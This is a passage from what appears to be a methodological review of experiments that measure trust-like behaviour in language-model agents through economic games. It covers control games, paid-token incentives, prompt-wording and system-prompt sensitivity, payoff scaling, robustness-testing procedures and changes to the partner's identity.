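An agent may also hold back because it dislikes risk in general. To separate trust from attitudes to risk, Xie and colleagues borrowed two pairs of games from human research. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser devised the first pair in 2004, and Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning devised the second in 2012. In each game, the player either refuses and takes a guaranteed amount or accepts an uncertain outcome.

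| Game | Refuse | Accept, good outcome | Accept, bad outcome | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-acceptable-probability game | $10 each | $15 each | Agent $8, partner $22 | The partner's choice |
| Risky dictator game | $10 each | $15 each | Agent $8, partner $22 | Chance |
| Lottery with a person | Agent $5, partner $0 | $10 each | Agent $0, partner $20 | The partner's choice |
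| Lottery with a gamble | Agent $5 | Agent $10 | Agent $0 | Chance, with no partner |

In the first pair, let *p* be the probability of the good outcome. A player who cares only about their own average earnings should accept once the uncertain option is worth at least $10:

$$15p + 8(1-p) \ge 10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

A cautious player would want better odds than that in both games. Comparing the games shows whether a player wants better odds from a person than from chance. Suppose someone accepts the chance device at 35% but won't rely on a partner below 50%. The money and the risk are identical, so the extra 15 percentage points reflect a dislike of being let down by a person. Economists call this betrayal aversion, and it is a reason to distrust people regardless of how likely they are to cheat.

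In the human experiment, participants named the lowest probability they would accept. Xie and colleagues judged that language models would struggle with that concept, so they stated a probability *p* in the prompt, ran the games at ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 and counted how many characters chose to trust at each. The share that trusted generally rose with *p* for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and text-davinci-003, and GPT-4's curve was closest to the human one. For smaller models such as Vicuna-13b, the share often didn't rise.

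A player that only maximised its average payoff would also respond to the odds, refusing at 0.1 and 0.2 on this grid and accepting from 0.3 upwards. Xie and colleagues print the reasoning of a police officer played by GPT-4, who refuses at 0.1 because the risk seems too great and accepts at 0.9. Accepting is worth $8.70 on average at 0.1 and $14.30 at 0.9, so the payoff-maximising player would make the same two choices. Choices between about 0.3 and 0.6 are more informative, because caution and fear of betrayal can still lead a player to refuse a profitable bet there. To detect betrayal aversion in an agent, a researcher would then have to compare its acceptance rates in the two games at the same odds, but Xie and colleagues instead discuss how acceptance rises with *p*.

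Generosity complicates the 2/7 threshold too. If the agent accepts, the partner gets at least $15 instead of $10. Suppose the agent values each of the partner's dollars at *w* of its own. It should then accept when

$$p \ge \frac{2 - 12w}{7(1-w)}$$

When *w* is zero, the threshold is again 2/7. When *w* is one sixth, the threshold is zero, so an agent that values the partner's dollar at about 17 cents should accept at any odds. An agent that accepts at *p* = 0.1 may therefore be generous rather than mistaken or unusually trusting. The comparison between the two games is still valid because generosity lowers the threshold equally in both.

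A flaw in the wording of the risky dictator prompt may blur that comparison. Xie and colleagues explain that the other player can't make any decisions, and then ask "Would you trust the other player?", even though chance alone decides the outcome. A model that reacts to the warm connotations of "trust" would do so in both games, making the two curves look more alike than they should. Affonso's study avoids this by labelling the options with neutral letters and shuffling both the letters and their order.

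### A person against a gamble

In the second pair, the probability of a good outcome is fixed at 46%. Accepting pays the agent 0.46 × $10 = $4.60 on average, slightly less than the certain $5 from refusing, so a player who cares only about their own money and doesn't enjoy gambling should refuse in both games. Among people, 29% took the gamble and 54% relied on the other person. With GPT-4, the figures were 21% and 72%. Most of the other models also relied on the other player more often than they gambled, but Vicuna-13b was an exception.

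Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to a "prosocial preference", an inclination to trust other people in social situations. GPT-4's gap of 51 percentage points is about twice the human gap of 25, so its apparent trust is strongest in this comparison. Generosity could also affect this comparison more than the others.

In the printed prompt, an agent that refuses to trust the partner keeps $5 and leaves the partner with nothing. An agent that accepts gives the partner $10 if the partner cooperates and $20 if not. At the stated odds, the partner can expect

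$$0.46 \times 10 + 0.54 \times 20 = 15.40$$

Accepting therefore costs the agent an average of 40 cents and brings the partner $15.40. An agent would turn that down only if it valued a dollar for the partner at less than 3 cents. The gamble has no partner, so kindness gives no reason to accept. A character who was sure that the partner would keep everything could still "trust" them, just to avoid sending them home with nothing. Kindness could also explain the choices of the people in the original study. In a better control, chance would decide the outcome but another player would still receive the money.

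Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran a control of this kind with a newer model, Qwen3-32B. They were studying whether descriptions of AI users in training data change how a model treats people. They further trained one version of the model on documents in which people mostly use AI to help others, and another on documents in which people mostly use it to exploit others. Both versions then played Xie and colleagues' trust game. In some rounds, a random device rather than the partner determined how much was returned. The partner still received whatever the device didn't send back, so a transfer benefited the partner in both conditions.

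When the prompt listed ten past exchanges with meagre returns, the model trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device with the same record. Generosity towards the recipient can't explain that gap, and neither can arithmetic, because the displayed returns were identical. The gap came from who controlled the return. But sending $7 to a device that hardly ever pays is a poor investment, so it would be wrong to describe the model as sensible about chance and suspicious only of people.

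The other version sent $4.3 to a person with the bad record and $5.4 to the device, a much smaller gap. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. After training on exploitative users, it also sent more to the device ($3.5) than to the person ($1.5), but the gap was smaller than in the first model.

They also asked the models, in a separate request, how much they expected back if they sent the full $10. This question is easy to add to any trust game, and it measures the expectation that the transfer is supposed to reflect. The transfers sometimes didn't match the expectations. With an AI user whose record showed ten generous exchanges, both versions of Qwen expected about $15 back, but one sent about $8.6 and the other $3.7. If expectations about the partner drove the transfers, two players with the same forecast should have sent similar amounts. In the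 dictator game, the version trained on helpful users gave more to an AI user on average, though the other version's gifts varied a lot between training runs. The training seems to have changed generosity as well as expectations, so not all of the difference in transfers can be attributed to trust.

### Paying a language model

All of these games use imaginary money. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) tried to offer a real incentive to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that Xie and colleagues also tested. OpenAI charged 2 cents per thousand tokens, so the researchers decided to "pay" the model by buying tokens.

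The model was told that the experimenter would buy a fixed number of tokens, X, if it wrote "B", and between zero and 3X if it wrote "A". Choosing "A" required trust because the experimenter could save money by buying nothing. The value of X ranged from $5.30 to $16.20 in steps of 10 cents, which gave 110 games in each condition. At $10, for example, the model chose between a guaranteed purchase of 500,000 tokens and a purchase of anywhere from zero to 1.5 million. Johnson, the experimenter, played the partner with his own money so that he also had a stake.

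In the hypothetical condition, the researchers asked the model to imagine the same offer, and nobody bought anything. In a non-social control, a randomising device set the number of tokens between zero and 3X. The table shows how many times out of 110 the model chose "A".

| Condition | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, real tokens | 103 | 77 |
| Trust game, hypothetical | 26 | 45 |
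| Random device, real tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Random device, hypothetical | 10 | 3 |

The control rules out a general bias towards the letter "A" and a general preference for uncertainty. When the tokens were real, the model took the certain X every time. If anything, this was too cautious, since the device would deliver 1.5X on average if every number from zero to 3X were equally likely. The model took the risk only with the human. That could be trust, or an assistant's habit of leaving decisions to the person it is talking to.

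The difference between real and hypothetical tokens is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, the closing questions also differed, with "What will you write" for real tokens and "What would you write in that hypothetical scenario" for hypothetical ones. When Johnson and Obradovich made the questions identical and automated the queries in the second experiment, the gap shrank from 70 percentage points to 29. The amount at stake made no detectable difference in either experiment. Their significance tests probably also overstate the certainty, because the 110 games used the same prompt with only a number changed, and in a pilot the model had answered repeated prompts consistently.

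The purchases can't have caused even the remaining gap, because Johnson made them after the model had answered. A language model computes its answer from the prompt, so the probability of each answer would have been the same if Johnson had made the same promise and then bought nothing. The word "hypothetically" and the phrasing around it changed the model's choices.

The money in this experiment went to OpenAI, so the model had no more of a stake than it has in a game with imaginary dollars. People also choose before they receive any money, acting only on the belief that it will come, but they do then receive it. Johnson and Obradovich claim only to study trust-like behaviour, not whether the model has any concept of trust. They do show that researchers shouldn't assume a model will behave the same way in hypothetical and "real" games, even though it can't collect the money in either.

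## Varying the prompt to see what produces the result

If the word "hypothetically" can change how often a model takes a risk, other parts of a prompt may matter just as much. A tester can find out by changing one part at a time and rerunning the game. Xie and colleagues printed their prompts in full, so those prompts are well suited to this kind of test.

### The parts of a trust-game prompt

Xie and colleagues print five of their 53 characters as samples, and all five have admirable traits. The chef is outgoing and warm, the paediatrician is compassionate, the police officer follows a strict code of ethics, and the engineer and the fashion designer are gifted and driven. None is stingy, suspicious or short of money. If the other 48 are similar, the characters are nicer than a random sample of people would be, and the adjectives may account for some of the $6.9 that GPT-4 sent.

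The personas printed for the follow-up tests end by telling the model to forget that it is an AI and act as a human being. This instruction probably helps by discouraging replies about how an AI has no need of money. It also changes the question from what the model would do to what it predicts a person like Emily would do. That suits a claim about resemblance to people, but a tester making a claim about the model's own disposition needs runs without the instruction. Deleting the whole persona removes the character as well as the instruction.

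The rules carry suggestions too. Xie and colleagues ask how much the player would "give", which is the usual word for presents. The prompt in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) uses "send" instead, and also tells the player that the two will never interact again. Xie and colleagues leave that out of their one-shot game, and a model that expects more rounds has a selfish reason to start generously. (The wording also affects how easily a model recognises a famous experiment, which matters for comparisons with human data.)

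The prompts also use the word "trust" for choices that don't depend on a partner's decision. The risky dictator game prompt asks about trusting a partner who decides nothing, and the prompt for the lottery with no partner offers the option to "trust the bet". The two lottery prompts end with different questions. The one with a partner ends with "Would you choose not to trust or trust the other player?", and the one without ends with "Should you choose trust or distrust?" The first asks what the character would do, the second sounds like a request for advice, and the options are in the opposite order. Nobody can tell from these prompts how much the closing questions contributed to GPT-4's large gap between the two lotteries.

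A language model writes its reply from left to right, so the order of the fields in the answer format matters. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints prompts that ask for a contribution and then for the reasoning. A model with no hidden reasoning stage has already written the number when it starts to explain, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Asking for the reasoning first would make it part of the process that leads to the number.

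Even the layout of a persona can affect how often agents cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every agent had the persona of a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

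Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and counted each whole game as one observation, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Repeated play within a game may have enlarged it, because an agent that defects early gives its partner a reason to defect for the rest of the game. A one-shot trust game might show a smaller gap. A tester who had tried only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that layout matters more than almost anything else, but it made no apparent difference to DeepSeek.

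### Telling the agent to trust, and telling it to think

Xie and colleagues also added a direct command to the persona, telling the agent either that it "need[s] to" trust its partner or that it "must not". A few models, including GPT-4, sent more money after the first command and less after the second. Most followed only the command not to trust; text-davinci-003, for example, sent $1.26 less on average. Xie and colleagues conclude that an agent's trust is easier to undermine than to enhance, and that malicious actors might exploit this.

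The commands differ in strength, though, because "must not" is a prohibition and "need to" is closer to advice. "You must trust" would have been a fairer opposite. An agent that already sends $7 can also raise that by only $3 but lower it by $7, although this doesn't explain the models that started low.

The command to trust may make the model more generous rather than more trusting. In one printed reply to the command, a doctor played by GPT-4 sends all $10 and says it trusts the partner to reciprocate, but adds that it places "no expectations on the return". Under Cox's definition, money sent without regard to any return is a gift. Repeating the command in the dictator game, where the partner can't send money back, would show whether it raises trust or just generosity.

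In another test, Xie and colleagues added "you must think step by step" to the prompt. Most models changed the amount they sent, but GPT-4's average rose by only 2 cents. This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because the agents already had to write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum, so both versions of the prompt asked for written reasoning.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had agents play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it, with up to five rounds of offers. Some agents answered directly, some thought step by step, and others reasoned about their own or their partner's beliefs and desires. Each agent also had an assigned disposition, which was greedy, fair or selfless. The researchers scored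 how far the agents' choices were from the shares they expected of people with those dispositions. Over 2,700 games with six models, the assigned disposition changed these scores much more than the request for reasoning did.

The outcome also depended on the partner's disposition. In a small follow-up with newer models, a greedy Claude Opus 4.8 kept about 90% of the money against a selfless partner, but ended with an even split against a fair or greedy one.

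Some models reason at length before every answer, whatever the prompt asks for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared such models with conventional ones in a public-goods game. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a common project. The software multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares the result equally. The group gains when everyone contributes, but each agent in a large enough group earns more by contributing nothing. Each round, the agents can also choose to join a group whose members may reward or punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69.3% of its decisions, while the four conventional models never did.

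These models differ in many other ways, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Within o3-mini alone, average payments actually rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

### Ten wordings and eight system prompts

Companies usually deploy a model with a long system prompt, which experimenters often overlook. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) varied the system prompt and the wording of the task in a dictator game with no persona. It tested eight models, all now old: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

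The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction by hand and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 1, which gave up to 100 replies per condition. They then tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one at a time and keeping the other two at their defaults ("You are a helpful assistant", 10 and the dollar sign). One system prompt was empty, three were very short, and four were long prompts that the makers of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini had used in their products. The amounts included numbers with 20 decimal places, and the units included litres of water and kilograms of rice.

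Most models centred on an even split under every system prompt, amount and unit. When they departed from it, they mostly gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was the exception, more often keeping the larger share. The models were more generous than people, who give away about 28% in dictator games, according to a meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues cite.

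The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's long prompt had little effect on any model, so length alone can't be the cause. Einwiller and colleagues don't isolate which sentences in the DeepSeek and Grok prompts caused the change. Their account is also inconsistent. They list Llama both among the models that changed and among those that didn't change significantly. They also say DeepSeek barely left the even split in any setting, although it shifted under its own system prompt.

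Gemini's strangest responses were to changes in amount and unit. It gave away a larger share when the amounts were larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, so a difference in value can't explain the result, as it could if the units were dollars and bitcoins.

Some of the variation could come from how the researchers read the replies. Each model answered freely, then converted its own answer into the amount kept and the amount given. If it confused the two players in this step, its generosity would appear to have changed. The researchers also discarded refusals and unusable answers, so a system prompt that provoked more refusals could change the average without changing the remaining choices. Free text did let them study the explanations. DeepSeek, for instance,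 gave more explicit justifications for even splits than for uneven ones.

Although nobody in this experiment could return money, the results matter for trust games. A commercial system prompt that makes a model more generous will probably raise transfers in the trust game too, and a tester who runs only that game may mistake the increase for trust. Cox's subtraction still works if both games use the same system prompt, but not if a researcher takes the dictator result from a study that used a different prompt.

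### Changing the size of the numbers

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, scaled the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to game theory, an ideal player should not react to this change at all, whereas for most changes of wording it is hard to say how much an ideal player should react. In the game, two suspects try to keep their penalties low. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10.

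The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same number λ, from 0.01 to 1,000. If an agent cares only about its expected penalty, and options *A* and *B* carry penalties *c*, then for any positive λ

$$E[\lambda c_A] < E[\lambda c_B] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E[c_A] < E[c_B]$$

The better choice is therefore the same at every scale. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games, each against a copy of itself, at ten scales and in five languages. The prompt included one of two personas, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates over the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one.

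| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, λ of 0.1 or less | Persona effect, λ of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Every model changed its behaviour with the scale, and Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. Oddly, all five models cooperated more at the smallest scales when the prompt described them as selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at the larger scales too.

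Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possible cause is the criminal interrogation story, since a "cooperative" suspect ordinarily means one who helps the police, which is the opposite of cooperating with the other suspect. This wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reverse at larger scales. The smallest scales also turn whole numbers into decimals such as 0.06, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of its format.

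Language also had a large effect. Within each model, the range of cooperation over the ten scales was about twice as wide in some languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese templates, which the researchers took from an earlier project, list the outcomes as penalties and then tell the player to maximise its reward. A model that took this literally might aim for the largest number, which is the worst outcome. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as five different prompts and draw no conclusions about Arabic or Chinese as languages, or about culture. The mismatch doesn't undermine the effect of scale within a language, because the template stays fixed while λ changes.

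### Results that survived rewording

Other results change little when the prompt is reworded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public-goods game as a story about a community project, in which members "invest" and choose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group, but kept the payoffs the same. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original prompt and 94.0% under the new one.

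Llama had little room to rise, but it could have fallen a long way and didn't. However, the second figure comes from one run. The same rewrite cut the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding from 69.3% to 45.7%. The researchers regard o1-mini's basic behaviour as unchanged because it still contributed far less than Llama. That is fair as a claim about which model cooperates more, but less fair as a claim about how often o1-mini free-rides.

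Single runs of this game may also be very noisy. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which makes contributing more worthwhile, o1-mini's contributions fell from 26.9% of its tokens to 7.1%. The model could be responding to incentives backwards, but random variation between runs seems more likely.

Yadav and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash reword the system prompts in a pilot with GPT-4o as a greedy proposer. Acceptance rates moved by at most 2 percentage points, and the average distance from the expected human share moved by no more than 0.1 on a ten-dollar scale. This is evidence of stability, but the measure misses some changes. Any greedy opening demand of $7 or more counts as a perfect match, so a shift from $7 to $9 wouldn't register. An agent told to be greedy also has less room to drift than one with no assigned disposition. The pilot can't show that wording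 is unimportant for fair or selfless agents, or for other models.

### When sensitivity is a fault

A change in behaviour is a fault only if nothing relevant to the decision has changed. Ye and colleagues separate "context-relevant" changes, which alter the situation under study, from "context-irrelevant" ones, which alter only its presentation. Replacing a paragraph with bullets, or "Bitcoin" with "BTC", has no bearing on whether a stranger will return money, so a result that depends on either change is about the prompt.

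Changing the story around a game can change how much a model cooperates, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played social dilemmas described either as business or as sharing between friends. The friendly version raised cooperation by about 44 percentage points, or 31 after Gharagozlou deliberately shrank the measured effect by 30%. Gharagozlou counts any such shift as a lack of robustness, which seems too strict for a study of trust. People have good reasons to treat friends and business contacts differently, so an agent that ignored the distinction would be a poor imitation of a person. Information about the partner's identity and past behaviour is relevant in the same way.

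Changes in amount are an intermediate case. A person might reasonably give away half of $10 but not half of $10 million. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they predict no effect only for an agent that cares only about the stated penalties, and the story and persona may bring in other concerns. Still, it is hard to think of a concern that would make a selfish agent more cooperative than a cooperative one when the penalties are small.

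Whether a shift in behaviour counts against the model also depends on the claim being tested. People's choices shift between logically equivalent descriptions too, so if the claim is that an agent simulates people, its choices should shift when theirs do, in the same direction and by a similar amount. If the claim is that the model has a stable disposition, the same shift is evidence against it. A code reviewer in a pipeline should check more carefully when its instructions mention that an error would have serious consequences, but not because the coder used bullet points.

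### A procedure for testing the prompt

These results suggest a way to test a trust game before drawing conclusions from it.

1. Fix the claim, and write down what would count against it. "The model sends more when the partner can return money" is specific enough to fail. Ye and colleagues recommend choosing the variations and the criteria before running anything, which stops a researcher from deciding afterwards that an awkward wording wasn't really equivalent.
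2. Write about ten neutral versions of the game. Each should give the same rules, the same information and the same options, without words such as "trust" unless the study is about those words. This is harder than it sounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares three supposedly equivalent descriptions of a bluffing game, but only one contains the word "bluff", along with a worked example of bluffing. The other two display the legal moves more prominently. Einwiller and colleagues wrote their versions by hand because they doubted that a model's rewrites would stay neutral.
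3. Cross the versions with several system prompts, so that every wording appears with every system prompt. An empty prompt, a short one and two long commercial ones would cover most of the range. Einwiller and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a long system prompt matters more for some amounts than for others.
4. Remove the persona and the order to act human separately. This takes four conditions: both, neither, the character alone and the order alone.
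5. Report the spread for each model, including the lowest and highest averages and the number of wordings in which the claim held. An average over models can hide a great deal. Cooperation in the study by Han and colleagues varied by 15 percentage points over the ten scales when they pooled the five models, but Grok's varied by 64.

Ten wordings, four system prompts, four persona conditions and two games (trust and dictator) make 320 conditions. Ten replies to each would make 3,200 replies per model, which is affordable for most models because the prompts are short. A researcher on a tight budget should cut repeats before wordings.

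The reason is statistical. Suppose a researcher uses 10 wordings with 10 repeats each and gets 100 replies. If one wording happens to encourage generosity, all ten of its replies will tend to be high, so the tenth adds less information than a reply to a new wording would. Let *k* be the number of wordings, *m* the number of repeats and ρ the correlation between replies to the same wording. The number of independent replies that would carry the same information about the average is

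$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, this comes to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10 \times 10}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = \frac{100}{5.5} \approx 18$$

If the transfers have a standard deviation of $2, a researcher who treats the 100 replies as independent will report a standard error of 20 cents, when the correct figure is about 47 cents. More repeats hardly help, because with ten wordings and this correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 20. Spreading the same 100 replies over 50 wordings, with two repeats each, raises it to about 67.

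The correction can change a paper's conclusions. Yadav and colleagues ran ten games in each of 270 set-ups and at first analysed all 2,700 as if they were independent. When they allowed for the similarity of games within a set-up, seven of the eight significant effects of reasoning method were no longer significant. The effects of the proposer's disposition, which were larger, remained significant.

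The calculation applies when a researcher wants to generalise beyond the wordings in the experiment. For a product with one fixed prompt, 100 replies to that prompt are 100 useful observations about it. The choice of wordings also adds less error to a comparison of two games than to a single average, as long as both games use the same set of wordings. If the word "give" raises transfers by a dollar in both the trust game and the dictator game, that effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

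## Changing the partner's record and identity

In a one-shot game, nobody could tell the five-dollar program from a mildly trusting person. But it doesn't trust anyone in particular, because no information about a partner would change what it sends. To find out whether an agent is any different, a tester has to change the partner and keep the rest of the game the same. There are four main ways to do this:

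- In repeated play, the partner builds up a record as the game goes on. For the reasons given earlier, a scripted partner works better than a second model.
- With a supplied record, the tester writes the partner's past exchanges into the prompt and asks for a single decision.
- With a changed description, the rules and any record stay fixed while the partner becomes a woman, a doctor or another AI.
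- With a random device, chance decides how much comes back, but the past returns are the same as the person's. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should treat the two alike.

The first two methods also need a memoryless baseline, in which the same model plays the same game with no record to read. Otherwise, a low transfer to a bad partner may just be the amount the model usually sends.

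### Sixteen pairs over seven rounds

Xie and colleagues had 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 agents play the trust game for seven rounds. They looked for three patterns they had noticed in 16 human pairs from an earlier experiment. The table shows the share of agent pairs that fitted each pattern.

| Pattern | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee returns more than the trustor sent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
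| The share returned changes by no more than 10% between rounds | 87.5% | 56.25% |
| The amounts don't fluctuate often | 100% | 43.75% |

Xie and colleagues call GPT-4's behaviour over time highly human-like. However, the first pattern is easy to meet because the experimenter triples the money, so a trustee that always returns half will meet it in every round. The other two patterns are easier to meet when behaviour stays constant. Two programs, one that always sends $5 and one that always returns half, would score 100% on all three patterns without reacting to each other.

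The share that human trustees returned was stable until the last round, when a trustee no longer needs the partner's trust. A fixed habit wouldn't produce that change. The agents' prompts don't specify the number of rounds, so the agents couldn't have reacted to the last one. Xie and colleagues also don't report how many human pairs fitted each pattern, so we can't judge whether the agents, at 87.5%, are more or less regular than people.

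The GPT-4 trustor described earlier raised its transfer from $7 to $8, citing its partner's steady returns. This shows some response to the partner's record, but the partner never let it down. A scripted trustee could return half for three rounds, keep everything for two, and then return half again. An agent that trusted its partner because of the record should send less after the bad rounds, and the tester could see how long its transfers take to recover.

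### What a model expects before it sees a record

How an agent reacts to a partner's record depends partly on its prior, meaning what it expected before seeing the record. A trustee who returns 40% has returned more than expected if the agent's prior was 20%, and less if it was 60%. Yan and colleagues tried to measure this prior with the repeated guessing method outlined earlier.

The model doesn't play the game. The prompt asks it to imagine that it is a behavioural economics researcher and to predict what a "Player B" will return. One run goes like this:

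1. The researchers pick a starting share, such as 0.9.
2. Software generates five past exchanges in which the first player sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. After tripling, the five recipients hold $75 between them, and each dollar has a 90% chance of going back.
3. The model reads the five exchanges and predicts what share the next recipient will return.
4. The software generates five new exchanges from that prediction, and the model, which no longer sees the old ones, predicts again.

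Suppose the model combines evidence with its prior as probability theory recommends. Let *m* be the share it expected at the start and *s* the weight of that expectation, measured in dollars of past evidence. If *y* of the 75 dollars went back, its best prediction is

$$\hat r = \frac{sm + y}{s + 75}$$

Each prediction stays close to the evidence but moves a little towards *m*. Since the next batch of evidence comes from the prediction, these small moves add up. With *m* at the human average of 0.372 and *s* at 17, a run that starts at 0.90 would average 0.80 after one step and 0.72 after two. After 20 steps, less than 2% of the original gap from *m* would remain. Yan and colleagues did 270 real runs for each model, from nine starting points, and these behaved similarly, typically settling within 20 steps.

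This procedure estimates the average of the model's prior more reliably than its spread. In theory, it recovers the whole prior only if the model draws each answer at random from the range of shares it considers plausible. If the model instead gives its single best estimate, as in the formula, the final answers will have the right average but too little spread. With the numbers above, a prior with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points would appear to have one of about 8.

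Yan and colleagues compared the results with Johnson and Mislin's human figures for the share returned. GPT-4.1 came closest of the 20 models. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 expected lower returns than the human average, while the expectations of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if each model switched between two views of human nature. Small differences matter because a trustor makes a small profit at the human average, but an agent that expects 30% back should expect to lose 10 cents on each dollar it sends.

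The human figures, however, record what trustees returned, not what people expected them to return, and their standard deviation measures how much the averages vary between experiments. Individual trustees vary far more, as the 1995 experiment showed, so a sensible person's beliefs about one stranger should be much more spread out than this benchmark. GPT-4.1 may also have been trained on the published averages, and a prompt about being a behavioural economics researcher may lead it to recall them.

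To check the prior they had elicited from GPT-4.1, Yan and colleagues used it to predict how much the model would return when it played the trustee. The typical error was 0.119, only slightly below the 0.127 they got using the human figures. Assuming that every share was equally likely gave an error of 0.161. They didn't test whether the prior predicts how much the model *sends*, which is the more important question for a study of trust.

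### Women, language models and Elon Musk

Xie and colleagues also changed the description of the partner in the one-shot game. Replacing "player" with "female player" raised GPT-4's average transfer by $0.55, while "male player" lowered it by $0.21. Most of the other models also sent more to women. Xie and colleagues interpreted this as greater trust towards women, but they didn't repeat the comparison in the dictator game, so it could equally be greater generosity.

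The prompt pairs the agent with "another male player", which implies that the agent's own character is male. That fits Javier the chef but contradicts the persona of Emily Johnson. For some characters, the prompt therefore changes the partner's gender and also makes the agent's own description inconsistent.

The comparison between human and AI partners has a bigger problem of this sort. Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less than usual to a language model, and most of the other models also favoured the human. Xie and colleagues conclude that agents place more trust in people than in other agents. Here is how the two prompts differ:

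| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Where the identity appears | One sentence at the end of the persona | Throughout the rules of the game |
| Description | "a real person" | "a complicated LLM" |
| Opening of the game | "You're taking part in an experiment" | "Suppose you are in an experiment" |
| Final question | How much to give "the other player" | How much to give "it" |

"Complicated" is an unfavourable description of a business partner, and "suppose" makes the whole game hypothetical. Hypothetical framing changed a model's choices in Johnson and Obradovich's experiment. The different pronoun may also matter. Any of these differences could lower the transfer even if the partner being an AI had no effect. A fair comparison would use one template and change only one phrase, such as "a person" to "an AI agent".

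Yan and colleagues kept their template fixed and changed only who one of the players was. Under their method, GPT-4.1's expected return ranged from 29.8% to 44.7% over a set of characters that included a doctor, an AI, Elon Musk and Mahatma Gandhi. To explain the differences, they wrote four artificial characters who were high or low in warmth (*W*) and competence (*C*), coded as 1 or 0, and fitted the equation

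$$r = 0.184 + 0.161\,W + 0.017\,C + 0.086\,WC$$

The equation gives a predicted return of 18.4% for a cold, incompetent character. Competence alone raises this to 20.1%, warmth alone to 34.5%, and both together to 44.8%. GPT-4.1 then rated the named characters on both scales. Musk's ratings of 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence give a predicted return of about 30%, and Gandhi's ratings of 0.95 and 0.90 give about 43%. Across all the characters, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation.

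Yan and colleagues attached the descriptions to the player who sends the money, so their result is that GPT-4.1 expects recipients to treat warm senders better. They suggest that people may trust Malala Yousafzai more than Mark Zuckerberg, but the result doesn't rank whom GPT-4.1 trusts. Testing whether it would send more to Gandhi would require attaching the descriptions to the recipient instead.

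### Babysitters, loans and religion

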